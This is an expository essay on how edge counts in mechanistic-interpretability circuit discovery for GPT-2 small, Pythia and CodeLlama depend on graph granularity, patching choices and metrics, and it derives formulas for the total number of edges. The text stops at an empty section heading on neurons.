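# Edge Counts in Automated Circuit Discovery and How They Grow with the Granularity of the Graph

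## Circuits, edges and the tests that decide which edges stay

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the internal steps by which a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Much of their work consists of looking for circuits, which are small parts of the network that are roughly sufficient for one particular behaviour. To find a circuit, they represent the network as a graph of components connected by edges and remove every edge the behaviour does not need. They often report the number of remaining edges as the circuit's size. Algorithms have taken over much of the edge removal since 2023, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) still lists automated circuit discovery among the field's tools.

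Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report two edge counts for GPT-2 small, a language model of 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Their algorithm found a circuit of 68 edges for a task about spans of years. For a task about who receives a gift, they used a circuit of 1,041 edges, which they rebuilt from one that people had found by hand. These counts don't show that the second behaviour takes about fifteen times as much machinery as the first, because they came from different procedures. Even within one procedure, the count depends not only on the model but also on choices the researcher makes before testing any edges: how finely to divide the model, what to put in place of a removed connection, how to measure the damage and how much damage to tolerate.

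### What an edge connects

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of ordinary artificial neurons), for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

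Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from each position up to and including the current one. It weights each value by how well the corresponding key matches the query, adds the weighted values together, and multiplies the result by one more matrix. An MLP reads only the vector at its own position, so in the task about years, an MLP at the end of the sentence can use the starting year only if a head has first moved it there (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*).

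Heads and MLPs don't pass their output to the next component in line. They add it to a running total, one for each token position, known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this total as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: at any depth it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write out what follows for a single component. If $y_0$ is the embedding, $y_j$ the output of component $j$, and $f_i$ the function that component $i$ computes, then

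$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ before } i} y_j\Big).$$

The sum inside the brackets is the reason edge counts get so large. Every earlier component has its own term in it, and a researcher can swap that one term for another value while leaving the rest alone, no matter how many layers lie in between. So a head in the first layer has a direct connection to the MLP in the last, although the program that runs the model never computes such a connection separately. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of these implied links "virtual weights" and obtain them by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one. Heads within one layer run in parallel, so no edge joins them, but the MLP of a layer comes after that layer's heads and does receive from them. (One complication is layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each component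 uses it. The scale depends on the whole sum, so the terms are not perfectly separate. Elhage and colleagues mostly leave it out of their account.)

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the clearest definitions of the terms, which are now fairly standard. The *computational graph* represents everything the model computes from input to logits. Its *nodes* are components, here heads and MLPs, and an *edge* represents one node's contribution to another's input. A *circuit* is a subset of the graph that connects the input to the logits and is meant to account for the model's behaviour on one task. Conmy and colleagues leave the choice of nodes to the researcher, since the model's structure does not fix it. The researcher may use single neurons, give a head's query, key and value separate nodes, or give every node a separate copy at each token position.

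### Three tasks

Most published edge counts concern a few very narrow behaviours. The best known is indirect object identification (IOI), introduced by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The rule is simple (find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other), and GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 generated examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI as its central task, partly because a one-token answer is easy to score and partly because there is existing literature to compare against.

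In the Greater-Than task, from Hanna, Liu and Variengien, a model completes a span of years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should put its probability on two-digit endings above 32. The usual score is the probability difference, which is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. GPT-2 small's average score is 81.7%.

In docstring completion, the model continues the documentation of a Python function. The prompt defines a function with the arguments `files, obj, state, size, shape, option`, then describes `state` and `size` on one line each. A third line opens with `:param`, and the model should continue with `shape`, the next argument. The model for this task is a transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, much smaller than GPT-2 small.

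### Patching one edge

To see whether an edge matters, researchers replace what it carries and observe the effect on the output. Hanna, Liu and Variengien give a worked example with the edge that runs from the MLP in layer 10 directly to the logits. They need a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the one about the war that began in 1732. The corrupted prompt is identical except that the war begins in 1701. The test then goes as follows:

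1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store what MLP 10 outputs at the last position.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, as far as the final sum from which it computes the logits.
3. In that sum, and only there, replace MLP 10's term with the stored one. The heads and the MLP of layer 11 still receive MLP 10's clean output.
4. Compute the logits and compare the result with an undisturbed run on the clean prompt.

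If MLP 10 normally raises the probability of years after the starting year, it will now raise the probability of years after 1701, including wrong answers such as 1715, and the probability difference will drop. Step 3 makes this a test of an edge. Earlier methods replaced the component's whole output, so everything downstream changed and a drop in performance could have come through any path.

Testing a complete circuit takes the same operation, applied to every edge outside the circuit at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov write the input to a node $v$ as

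$$\sum_{u \to v} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the circuit includes the edge from $u$ to $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. With every $i_{uv}$ at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every one at 0 it is equivalent to the model on the corrupted prompt.

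The value $z_u$ can differ from its value in a clean run, because patches further upstream may already have altered what $u$ receives. A retained edge can therefore carry damaged content, and an edge's importance can depend on which other edges have already been removed. In the IOI circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that do little in the normal model but copy the right name to the output once the heads that usually do so are disabled. Whether an edge from a backup head passes the test depends on what the researcher has removed before it.

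### What goes in place of a removed edge

The corrupted value is now the most common replacement. Zero ablation instead sets the contribution to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of prompts.

Wang and colleagues began by replacing removed outputs with 0, but found the results noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset, so taking it away can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. They therefore used means instead. They didn't average over IOI prompts, because one name occurs twice in all of them and the average would preserve that information. They used similar sentences with three unrelated names, grouped by template to preserve grammatical information. Conmy and colleagues prefer corrupted values, following an argument that both zeros and means can push the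 model into states that no real input produces. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov expect means and corrupted values to give similar results in practice, but don't test this.

The replacement value can change the edge count a lot. On the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues ran their algorithm twice at the same threshold. It kept 98 edges with corrupted values and 177 with zeros, and the larger circuit matched the model less well. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is known, zeros recovered it perfectly and corrupted values did poorly.

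With corrupted values, the circuit also depends on the choice of the second prompt. If a component's output is the same on both prompts, patching its edges changes nothing, so the algorithm removes them however much the model relies on them. Conmy and colleagues found this problem in the compiled transformers. Clean and corrupted prompts of the same length contain identical information about token positions, so the algorithm missed every component that used only positions until they randomised the position information as well. The published corruptions for IOI also differ. Conmy and colleagues swap in three new names, while Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov change only the second mention of the repeated name. I don't expect these two choices to select exactly the same edges, since the first removes the identity of both names and the second preserves it.

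### Measuring the damage

Deciding whether an edge matters requires measuring how much the output changes. Logit difference, the simpler of the two common measures, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Under the softmax, this equals the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the wrong one's. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on IOI corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

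Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole probability distribution of the full model, $G$, with that of the patched model, $H$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_{t} P_G(t) \ln \frac{P_G(t)}{P_H(t)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. It is 0 when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose that the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and "John" 0.10, with all other tokens lumped together at 0.30, and consider three invented circuits:

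| | Mary | John | Other | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Circuit B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| Circuit C | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 4.23 | 0.15 |

Circuit B gets a perfect score on logit difference, although it has lost half the probability of the right answer to unrelated words. It ranks last by KL divergence. Circuit C separates the names better than the model does, so a search that maximised logit difference would choose it over the full model. Conmy and colleagues found the same problem in real circuits, where small IOI subgraphs had logit differences above 15 and the full model scored 4.11 on their prompts.

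The choice of measure also affects which edges survive. Wang and colleagues identified heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. Cutting these heads improves the logit difference, so a search for a high logit difference removes them, and Conmy and colleagues could not recover them with that measure at any setting. They did recover the heads with KL divergence, but only in runs that also kept many other edges. They recommend KL divergence as the least flawed measure they tried.

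These measures are supposed to establish *faithfulness*. A circuit is faithful if the model behaves as it originally did on the task when every edge outside the circuit is patched. In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, summarise the result for the hand-found IOI circuit as a gap of 0.46 from the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

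### From lists of components to lists of edges

Wang and colleagues presented their IOI circuit as 26 attention heads in seven classes. A list of heads doesn't show how they interact, and much of the explanation depends on those interactions. One class of heads affects the final name-copying heads through their queries, steering them away from the repeated name. The same two groups could in principle interact through keys or values instead, which would change the explanation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien define the circuits approach by its search for important edges, which represent these interactions, as well as important nodes.

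Keeping a component also means keeping all its connections to the other kept components, including those that aren't needed. In the docstring model, eight hand-picked heads with all their connections come to 464 edges. The researchers who found that circuit thought far fewer edges mattered, but they couldn't check because they had no software for editing single edges. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the narrower proposal with 37 edges and measured a KL divergence from the model of 1.1, against 0.83 for the 464 edges, so the smaller circuit matched the model less closely. Bhaskar and colleagues argue more generally that removing whole components is too coarse to help much in explaining a computation. Working with edges requires a far larger search, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and testing them by hand soon becomes impractical.

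Three automated methods recur in the literature on edge counts. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, trains all the weights together to match the model with few edges, and then rounds each weight to 1 (keep) or 0 (remove).

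## How many edges a whole model has

All three methods start from the complete graph, so its number of edges is an upper limit on any count they report. It also determines much of the running time. ACDC tests edges one at a time, and Bhaskar and colleagues measured 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours, for a run on IOI with 200 examples in GPT-2 small. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, has about 120 times as many edges. At the same speed per edge, a run would take about 26 days, and each test would be much slower in a model of that size.

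Conmy and colleagues give edge totals for their graphs but no formula. The formula below follows from their wiring rules by arithmetic. It is not a published result, but it reproduces their totals exactly.

### Adding up the edges

Take a transformer with $L$ layers, each with $H$ attention heads followed by one MLP. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, explain why heads need more edges than MLPs. An MLP reads the stream through one matrix, while a head reads it through three, one each for its query, key and value. An earlier component can therefore reach a head by three routes. (They treat layer normalisation as part of the component doing the reading, so it adds no nodes or edges.)

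A head in layer $\ell$ can receive from the embedding and from the $H+1$ components in each of the $\ell-1$ earlier layers, which makes $1 + (H+1)(\ell-1)$ sources. In GPT-2 small, that is 1 source for a head in the first layer, 14 in the second and 144 in the last. Take one head from each layer and add up their sources:

$$S = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(1 + (H+1)(\ell-1)\big) = L + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2}.$$

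All the edges in the graph end at a head, an MLP or the output:

- Each layer has $H$ heads with three inputs apiece, so $3H \cdot S$ edges end at heads.
- An MLP has the same sources as the heads in its layer, plus those $H$ heads themselves. Over all layers this gives $S + LH$ edges.
- The output receives from the embedding and from every component, which gives $1 + (H+1)L$ edges.

The total is

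$$E = 3H \cdot S + (S + LH) + 1 + (H+1)L.$$

For GPT-2 small, $L$ and $H$ are both 12, so $S = 12 + 13 \times 66 = 870$ and

$$E = 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

About 96% of these edges end at a head's query, key or value, and 28,512 run from one head to another. The first term dominates in larger models too, so the total grows roughly as $1.5\,H^2L^2$. Doubling either the number of layers or the number of heads per layer roughly quadruples the total.

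The number of edges grows quadratically with the number of nodes, as Bhaskar and colleagues say. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) overstates this by describing the number of edges as exponentially larger than the number of nodes. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, including the input and output, and $2^{158}$ is a 48-digit number. The number of possible circuits does grow exponentially, because every edge can be in or out, and so does the number of paths from input to output. Conmy and colleagues identify the number of paths as the obstacle for causal scrubbing, an earlier technique for testing hypotheses about circuits, because it requires a partial model run for each path.

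### One model, four totals

The figure of 32,491 depends on a few conventions, and GPT-2 small has other totals under other conventions:

| Nodes and edges in the graph | Edges in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Heads with separate query, key and value inputs, plus three links inside each head | 32,923 |
| The same, without the links inside heads | 32,491 |
| Heads with a single input each | 11,611 |
| One node for each layer's attention and one for each MLP | 325 |

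The largest total, 32,923 edges, appears in the caption of an ACDC figure that shows part of a 443-edge circuit. This is 432 more than 32,491, or three extra edges for each of the 144 heads. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the convention that adds them. It splits each head into three nodes that receive the query, key and value inputs and one that sends the head's output onwards, with an edge from each receiving node to the sending node.

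These links add no circuits that the other edges couldn't already express, at least when corrupted values replace removed edges. Cutting the link from a head's query to its output gives the head its corrupted query, and so does cutting every edge into that query. The links add only 1.3% to the total, but they can make up a larger share of a small circuit, because each head that uses all three inputs adds three links.

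Giving each head a single input has a much larger effect, because it divides the biggest term by three. Counting pairs of nodes also gives the resulting total of 11,611 edges. The 158 nodes form 12,403 pairs, and every pair can share an edge except the 792 pairs of heads in the same layer, which leaves 11,611.

With whole attention layers as nodes, GPT-2 small has 24 components plus the input and output. Every pair is connected, which gives $26 \times 25 / 2 = 325$ edges. Even this small graph has $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, paths from input to output, because a path may pass through any selection of the 24 components. Dividing components into neurons, or giving each token position its own nodes, raises the number of edges far beyond 32,923. Tan and colleagues mention billions of edges between neurons for even a relatively small language model.

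Conmy and colleagues use two of these conventions in the same paper. The IOI circuit on its opening pages comes from a run with unsplit heads, which took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU. Most of their other GPT-2 results use the split graph, where runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. The edge count in the opening figure is therefore out of 11,611, even though the abstract mentions 32,000 edges.

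### Totals for other models

The formula can be checked against two small models without MLPs. Removing the MLP terms, and including the links inside heads, leaves

$$E = 3H\Big(L + H\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\Big) + 1 + HL + 3HL.$$

The docstring model has four layers of eight heads, so the sum is $1{,}248 + 33 + 96 = 1{,}377$. Conmy and colleagues also use a two-layer model with eight heads per layer to study induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. For that model the sum is $240 + 17 + 48 = 305$. Both sums match the totals they report, which is decent evidence that they counted the internal links throughout.

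Bhaskar and colleagues report two different edge counts for CodeLlama-13B. The model has 40 layers of 40 heads, so the formula without internal links gives 3,877,661 edges, which matches the 3.88 million in their text. Their results table lists 3,872,820 edges for the full model, which is 4,841 fewer. Exactly 4,841 edges leave the embedding: 4,800 to the heads, 40 to the MLPs and one to the output. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore probably left out the embedding as a source in the table, although they don't say so. The effect is tiny here, but in GPT-2 small the same omission would remove 445 edges, more than many published circuits contain.

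Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give totals for five models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models that share a design but differ in size. They leave the heads unsplit. Pythia also needs a small correction to the formula, because each layer runs its heads and its MLP side by side on the same input. A head therefore has no edge to the MLP of its own layer, and the $LH$ term disappears:

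$$E = (H+1)\,S + 1 + (H+1)L.$$

This matches all five published totals. The last column of the next table gives every model's total recalculated under one convention, with split heads, an embedding node and no internal links. Apart from the published totals, the numbers are calculated.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Published total | Total under one convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction model | 2 | 8 | 305 | 257 |
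| Docstring model | 4 | 8 | 1,377 | 1,281 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,923 | 32,491 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | 3,580 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 11,467 | 32,347 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 231,493 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | 27,545 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 231,493 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 | 40 | 3,872,820 | 3,877,661 |

Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers and heads, yet the published edge count for GPT-2 small is almost three times as high. Nearly all of that difference comes from splitting the heads. When both models are counted the same way, they differ by only 144 edges, which run from each head to the MLP in its own layer.

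Pythia-1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia-410M but about an eighth of the edges, because the edge count depends on the number of components and not on their size. Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128 heads in all, while Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16, or 384. Adding the MLPs gives 144 components against 408, a ratio of about 2.8. Edges grow roughly with the square of the number of components, which gives the factor of eight. Pythia-1B's extra parameters are in its larger matrices, since its residual stream is a vector of 2,048 numbers at each position, twice as wide as Pythia-410M's. The formula doesn't include width, so Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same layers and heads but differ in width, have identical totals.

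The formula assumes that every head has its own key and value, as in all the models above. Many newer models share keys and values among groups of heads. For those, a researcher has to decide whether to count an edge into a shared key once in total or once for each head that uses it.

### Which edges of a circuit to count

Before reporting how many edges a search returns, researchers have further choices to make, such as whether to remove dead ends. ACDC works backwards, so it tests the edges that leave a head before the edges that enter it. Suppose it keeps the edge from some head to the output. It may later delete every edge into that head because each one, taken by itself, makes too little difference. The head then receives only corrupted values and produces its corrupted output. The edge from the head to the output stays on the list, even though it already carries the corrupted value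 that ACDC would substitute if it removed the edge.

Conmy and colleagues deleted such edges from their opening IOI circuit, and they note that this leaves the computation unchanged because they patch with corrupted values. Deleting the edges might change the computation if they patched with zeros, because a component that receives only zeros can still produce a non-zero output from its bias terms. Edges into a component with no surviving path to the output need no separate cleanup. Removing one doesn't change the error, so ACDC deletes it at any positive threshold.

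Researchers can also choose whether to merge query, key and value edges. If a circuit keeps all three edges from an MLP to a head, they could report three edges or one connection. Merging makes the list shorter and easier to draw, but hides which route the earlier component uses. Tan and colleagues, who train a neural network to predict circuit edges from examples with known answers, pool the query, key and value labels in the configuration that did best in cross-validation. Merging edges after a split search can give a different result from searching an unsplit graph. Each test in the unsplit graph patches all three routes together, so three effects that are individually below the threshold can jointly exceed it, and the algorithm may keep a connection that a split search would have lost.

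The largest discrepancies come from edge counts derived from nodes. Conmy and colleagues compare ACDC with two methods that select components instead of edges. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask over the components, and HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) ranks them with gradients. To put all three methods on one chart, they count an edge whenever a node-based method keeps the components at both ends. The count is a fair measure of what those circuits leave intact, but it doesn't show which connections matter. Under this rule, adding one component to a circuit that already has many can add dozens of edges.

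Even "all the connections" of a set of components is ambiguous. The eight-head docstring circuit is listed with 464 edges, but there are only 126 among those heads, the input and the output, including the links inside the heads. The total is exactly 464 if we count the 344 edges from the eight heads to all later components, whether or not they belong to the circuit, the 96 edges from the input to all the model's heads, and the 24 links inside the eight heads. The paper doesn't state its rule, so this is a guess from the arithmetic, but it suggests that the figure includes many edges into heads outside the circuit.

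Bayat Makou and colleagues call a closely related practice source-level evaluation. It keeps every edge that leaves a component if at least one of those edges is in the circuit, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the algorithm selected. On their task, in which Pythia models copy a token from an earlier repeated sequence, source-level evaluation raised the measured accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. If a paper reports a short edge list next to a source-level score, the score belongs to a different circuit with many more edges.

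The same mismatch affects the circuits found by hand. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out that researchers tested the IOI and docstring circuits by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit, not by patching the edges outside it. The faithfulness scores therefore apply to sets of heads, and anyone who wants an edge count for either circuit has to decide which edges to count with those heads.

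### How 26 heads became 1,041 edges

Conmy and colleagues needed such edge lists to measure how well ACDC recovers known circuits. For IOI, they began with the diagram by Wang and colleagues, in which arrows join classes of heads. They replaced each arrow with edges from every head in one class to every head in the other, through either the query or the key and value, depending on the arrow. For example, four heads in one class send information to the queries of thirteen heads that write to the output, which makes 52 edges.

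The diagram contains no MLPs. Conmy and colleagues included all twelve, along with every connection between the MLPs and the 26 heads, the input and the output. The paper doesn't break down the resulting 1,041 edges, but applying its rules to the published classes gives this tally, with the full graph alongside:

| Edges | In the IOI reconstruction | In all of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| From MLPs to heads | 567 | 2,376 |
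| From heads to MLPs | 123 | 936 |
| Among the input, MLPs and output | 91 | 91 |
| From heads to other heads | 124 | 28,512 |
| From the input to heads | 45 | 432 |
| From heads to the output | 13 | 144 |
| Links inside heads | 78 | 432 |
| Total | 1,041 | 32,923 |

Three quarters of the reconstruction's edges (780) begin or end at an MLP. Only 124 edges, or 12%, run between heads, though these are the interactions Wang and colleagues set out to explain. The reconstruction keeps nearly a quarter of all the edges in GPT-2 small that touch an MLP, but fewer than one in two hundred of those between heads. This difference mostly reflects the decision to include every MLP connection without any finding about which ones matter, so it isn't evidence that IOI depends mostly on MLPs.

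Other reasonable decisions would have given very different numbers for the same 26 heads. Without the links inside heads, the count is 963. Merging the query, key and value edges as well brings it down to 526. Keeping the same heads and MLPs but counting every edge among them, as Conmy and colleagues do for Subnetwork Probing, brings it up to 1,848. (These three are arithmetic too.)

The reconstructed circuit, with 1,041 edges, has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts, and a KL divergence of 0.44. So it does a fair part of the task, but the test doesn't show how many of the MLP edges are unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the human-made circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones, and that this limits what their comparison of algorithms can show. The problem seems worse for IOI than they suggest, because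 an algorithm that correctly omitted most of the MLP edges would score lower for doing so.

The circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True" also has 1,041 edges. The match with IOI is a coincidence, because the IOI edges come from connecting groups of heads in a diagram, while the CodeLlama edges come from training weights on nearly four million edges.

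### How Greater-Than became 262 edges

The published Greater-Than circuit already contained MLPs, so Conmy and colleagues had less to add. They connected the groups in Hanna, Liu and Variengien's diagram member by member, as they had for IOI, and used the query, key and value routes for every connection between heads. Within each group, they connected MLPs to one another, such as those in layers 8 to 11, but did not connect heads. The resulting circuit has 262 edges. Its probability difference is 72%, compared with 84% for GPT-2 small on the same prompts, and its KL divergence is 0.078.

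One way to arrive at 262 is the following:

| Edges in the Greater-Than reconstruction | Number |
|---|---|
| From MLPs to the six heads in the middle layers | 89 |
| From three heads in the first layer to those six heads | 54 |
| Among MLPs | 42 |
| Links inside the nine heads | 27 |
| From the six middle heads to late MLPs | 23 |
| From the input | 13 |
| To the output | 10 |
| From a first-layer head to early MLPs | 4 |
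| Total | 262 |

This tally, unlike the IOI one, depends partly on guesses about which MLPs belong together. The total is correct, but some of the subtotals could be wrong.

The most important decision concerned the queries of the six middle heads. In the published circuit, these queries receive input from everything in the earlier layers. Conmy and colleagues noticed that those edges would make up more than half of the circuit if all were included, so they compromised by connecting the queries only to the earlier MLPs. The six heads are in layers 5 to 9 (counting from 0), and their queries have a calculated total of 539 incoming edges in the full graph, twice as many as the whole reconstruction. Following the published diagram literally would therefore have given a circuit of well over 600 edges, although the behaviour and its explanation would have been the same.

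This compromise carries over into later work. AutoCircuit, the software library that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for their Pythia experiments, includes an edge list for Greater-Than. According to its *greaterthan official* page, the list is based on the ACDC code. Researchers who score a new algorithm against this "official" circuit are therefore also scoring it against the decision to leave out most of the edges into those six queries.

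## What happens to the count when nodes are split more finely

The edge counts so far treat each MLP as a single node. In GPT-2 small, that node contains 3,072 neurons, so an edge from one MLP to another does not show whether the second MLP depends on all of the first one's neurons or only three of them. Researchers can find out by giving every neuron its own node. The edges in this finer graph can simply be counted, but how many of them the circuit needs depends on how the model does the task. One edge in the coarse graph can correspond to anywhere from one to several million needed edges in the finer graph.

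Most researchers still use the coarser graph. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a circuit discovery competition, describes nodes as typically whole submodules or attention heads. The competition used the *MIB* (2025) benchmark, whose definition of a circuit applies equally to circuits of heads and circuits of neurons, although their edge counts can differ by a factor of thousands.

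### The edges between neurons

Suppose a researcher splits both ends of an edge into $k$ parts. Each part of the sender can now influence each part of the receiver, so one edge becomes $k^2$. Splitting only one end gives $k$ edges. (The query, key and value split is an example of this, with $k = 3$ at the receiving end.)

An MLP can be split into its neurons because its output is the sum of what they write, plus a constant. The neurons in an MLP all read the same residual stream and don't feed one another, so the split adds no edges inside the MLP. The numbers in the next table are all calculated for GPT-2 small with its twelve MLPs split this way and its heads unchanged.

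| Edges | With whole MLPs | Multiplied by | With single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between MLPs | 66 | 3,072² | 622,854,144 |
| From MLPs to heads | 2,376 | 3,072 | 7,299,072 |
| From heads to MLPs | 936 | 3,072 | 2,875,392 |
| Between MLPs and the input or output | 24 | 3,072 | 73,728 |
| All others | 29,089 | 1 | 29,089 |
| Total | 32,491 | | 633,131,425 |

The finer graph has about 19,500 times as many edges as the coarse one. Almost all of the growth comes from splitting the 66 edges between MLPs, whose share of the total rises from 0.2% to 98%. The share of edges between heads falls from 88% to less than 0.01%, although the heads are unchanged. At the speed that Bhaskar and colleagues measured for ACDC, testing every edge of the finer graph once would take more than eleven years.

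*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* gives 2.3 million edges between the first MLP and the second, while the calculation above gives 9.4 million. The paper probably divides the first MLP at a different place. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers into the residual stream, and $768 \times 3{,}072$ is 2.36 million. The edge count therefore depends on whether a researcher takes "the neurons of an MLP" to mean the 3,072 neurons or the 768 outputs.

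The finer graph also has far more edges than the model has parameters (117 million). This is possible because the edges share parameters. Each neuron reads from the stream with 768 weights and writes to it with another 768, and these weights serve all of its edges. The strengths of the edges are what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights.

### Bounds on the smallest circuit

The size of the finer graph doesn't settle how many edges a circuit needs, but the coarse circuit does set some limits. Take the smallest coarse circuit $C$ that meets some target for faithfulness, and replace each of its edges with all the fine edges between the same two components. Every neuron then receives exactly the mixture of clean and corrupted terms that its MLP received before. The intervention is the same and so is the output. The smallest fine circuit therefore can't need more edges than this:

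$$m_{\text{fine}} \le \sum_{(u,v) \in C} k_u k_v,$$

where $k_u$ and $k_v$ are the numbers of parts in the sender and the receiver. (With corrupted values this is exact. With zeros, someone has to decide what happens to the constant in each MLP's output, which belongs to no neuron.)

The bound can be very loose. The 1,041-edge reconstruction of the IOI circuit has 66 edges between MLPs, 714 with an MLP at one end only, and 261 with no MLP at either end. The same circuit has about 625 million edges in the finer graph. It leaves out 97% of the coarse graph's edges but only 1.3% of the finer graph's, because it keeps every connection between MLPs and those connections make up nearly all of the finer graph.

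To get a lower bound on the fine edge count, we can merge the nodes of the smallest fine circuit back into coarse ones. The merged circuit includes a coarse edge if the fine circuit contains at least one of the corresponding fine edges, so it can't have more edges than the fine circuit. If it is also at least as faithful, then the smallest coarse circuit has no more edges than the smallest fine circuit, and splitting nodes can never reduce the number of edges required.

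Merging nodes puts back edges that the fine circuit had left out, so the argument assumes that extra edges never make a circuit less faithful. This assumption can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, and a circuit has to come within 0.5 of that. One MLP has a neuron that adds 4 and another that subtracts 3. Three other components add 1 each, and patching any contribution sets it to 0. In the neuron graph, the edge from the first neuron to the output is enough. In the coarse graph, the MLP contributes only $4 - 3 = 1$, so the circuit needs all four components and four edges. Splitting the MLP therefore cuts the smallest circuit from four edges to one.

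The one-edge circuit gets the right score by leaving out a component that works against the task along with three that make up for it. It describes the model poorly, and it might fail a measure that covers more than the logit difference. But trained models do contain components that work against the task, such as the heads that lower the correct name's logit in IOI, and some pruning results also suggest this. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* reports a logit difference on IOI of 3.179 for GPT-2 small, 3.203 for a circuit from node pruning and 3.210 for one from Edge Pruning. On Greater-Than, the corresponding scores are 0.371, 0.391 and 0.389. (This Greater-Than score ignores years within ten of the starting year, so it isn't comparable with the probability differences given earlier.) The gains are small, but in each case the removed parts had been lowering the score on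 balance.

Where extra edges do no harm, the count for a single coarse edge lies between 1 and $k_u k_v$. Its place in that range depends on how the components share the work. For an edge between two MLPs of GPT-2 small, the possibilities include these:

| How the work is divided | Fine edges needed |
|---|---|
| One neuron in the first MLP affects one neuron in the second | 1 |
| 100 neurons in the first each affect the same 100 in the second | 10,000 |
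| All neurons in the first affect one neuron in the second | 3,072 |
| All neurons in the first affect all neurons in the second | 9,437,184 |

An edge from an MLP to the output has the same count as the third row when all of the MLP's neurons matter, because the output has no parts to split. All four rows look identical in the coarse graph, where each is one edge. A search of the finer graph may not find the right row either, since an effect spread over nine million edges can leave each edge's share below a fixed threshold.

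### Neurons in GPT-2 small and in compiled programs

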